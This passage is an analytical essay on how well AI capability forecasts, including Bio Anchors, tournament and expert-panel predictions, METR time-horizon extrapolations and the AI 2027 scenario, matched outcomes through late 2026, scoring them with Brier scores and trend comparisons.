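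Another participant defended Cotra, arguing that reasoning had given AI about two years of progress almost for free, but that companies could not keep repeating this because a model that reasons for long enough costs more than a person. The participant added that reinforcement learning was far less efficient than ordinary training on text, and that its gains had been quick because it started from a low level.

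Time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. If the faster growth began at the start of 2024, horizons in November 2026 were about 33 times as long as the old trend would have made them. That is roughly three years of progress at the old rate, which is a large error for a forecast but much smaller than the 20 years in dispute. A one-off gain now looks less likely, though, because Kinniment and colleagues still found tenfold growth in November 2026. Each further year at that pace would put AI about another year ahead of the old trend.

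Some of this disagreement is about how to classify reasoning. If a modeller counts it as another improvement in algorithms, Cotra's framework has a place for it, and the faulty input is still the same one.

### The tournament of 2022

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, so the forecasts are a good test of expert elicitation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, with known outcomes. Four were about AI's results on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

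| Result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier score is about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

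The experts had an advantage only on AI. Across all the resolved questions, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

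The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of a group's answers was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. The choice of questions partly explains this, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the trend rule is a demanding standard for experts, and it doesn't require estimating the capacity of brains or computers.

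### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The institute's expert panel made similar mistakes at shorter range, when its members had seen much more of modern AI. In a survey in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader cautioned that the test had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one before, covering three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added only two to the total that AI models had solved. The experts' forecast was still far too low, but ability improved less than the scores suggest.

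Todd, a member of the panel, compared a wider set of forecasts with events in October 2026. The table combines some of that scoring with the panel's published medians. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the revenue figures are annualised.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | At least 33% by early 2026 |
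| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3; Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but still expected AI to take until 2030 to score 97%. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. These leaders may have better judgement, but they also see unreleased models and know their own companies' plans, which outsiders have to guess.

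The time-horizon forecasts contain a clue to what went wrong. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026. If horizons had doubled every seven months, as they did on METR's original trend, the figure at the end of the year would have been

1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.4 hours,

which is the experts' median. A doubling time of four months would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's answer. The experts may not have done this sum, but their answers fit the old trend well, and by then there was good evidence of a faster one. An early preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.

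Todd explains the earlier misses in much the same way. At the start of 2025 it was unclear whether the recent acceleration would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also underestimated how quickly a low score can grow. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in six months looks as if it is gaining two points every six months, which would take it to 8% after another year, but if it is doubling, it will reach 16%.

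### The famous mathematics problem

The least accurate forecast was for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In December 2024, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put this about 30 years away, in about 2054. Todd reports that 21 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

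Forecasters who answered later did somewhat better. In the November 2025 paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the problem counts as solved, that forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But spreading the 60% evenly over the 15 years would mean only about a 3% chance in the ten months up to OpenAI's announcement. Todd had put the chance by December 2027 at 7%, partly from a belief that solving hard problems with known answers was very different from having original ideas.

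In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the advance. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". They disagreed about whether training on problems with checkable answers would lead to new mathematics. Neither side could have settled that with figures for the brain's capacity or the speed of chips.

### Forecasts that extended a trend

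Forecasts that extended recent measurements of AI came closer, though they too mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised this to 24 in case the recent acceleration continued, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40.

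By March, Cotra had decided that her January forecast was much too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explained that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours after only two and a half months, though the measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours. METR had changed to harder tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but her January forecast looks more accurate than her later view that it was much too low.

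The *AI 2027* scenario has also held up fairly well. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues, several of whom had helped to write the scenario, estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as it had described. On that estimate, ten months of the scenario had taken about 11 to 14 months in reality. Revenue had grown faster than in the scenario, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion. Mowshowitz reads METR's report on Anthropic as showing that, by November, AI was also speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Many people had considered *AI 2027* extreme, and its authors presented it as a single most likely course of events, which is usually earlier than a median forecast.

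### How far these results can separate the methods

Ranking the methods by these scores would be a mistake, because the methods forecast different things. Bio Anchors made no predictions about FrontierMath, and the published scores for the panel don't test its members' views on algorithmic progress.

The misses are also correlated, so a dozen of them are not much more informative than one. Benchmarks, time horizons, revenue and mathematics all depended on whether the acceleration that began around 2024 would last. Someone who gave that a 40% chance in early 2025 would reasonably have based every median forecast on the slower trend, and then missed every time.

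Nearly all the errors about AI's abilities were underestimates, partly because Todd scored 18 months in which progress sped up. In the 1970s, Moravec calculated from brains and hardware that machines could match people's computing power within about ten years, and anyone who had scored him in the 1980s would have concluded that forecasters expect too much. Even in the recent period, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Anyone who now shifts every forecast toward faster progress to correct for past caution is relying on one 18-month period.

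Hindsight also affects which forecasts people score. Schmidt's prediction is easy to remember because it came true. To tell whether it reflected skill, one would need the rest of Schmidt's predictions and those of other equally bold forecasters.

Good hardware figures are not enough to produce an accurate forecast. Cotra's hardware figures were close, but her date still moved by about a decade when Crox's comparison corrected the rest of the growth rate. Like Cotra, experts who gave dates and scores without an explicit calculation expected AI to improve too slowly. The closest forecasts extended a measured trend over a year or two, without using an estimate of the brain's capacity. But Cotra was looking 30 years ahead in 2020, when METR had no time horizons to extend, and no trend-based forecast from that time looks as far ahead. Her estimate of the brain's capacity also remains untested,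 because no result since then can be used to check it on its own.

Accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of human extinction. The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores on that question will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.008, and the question will hardly distinguish the two groups.
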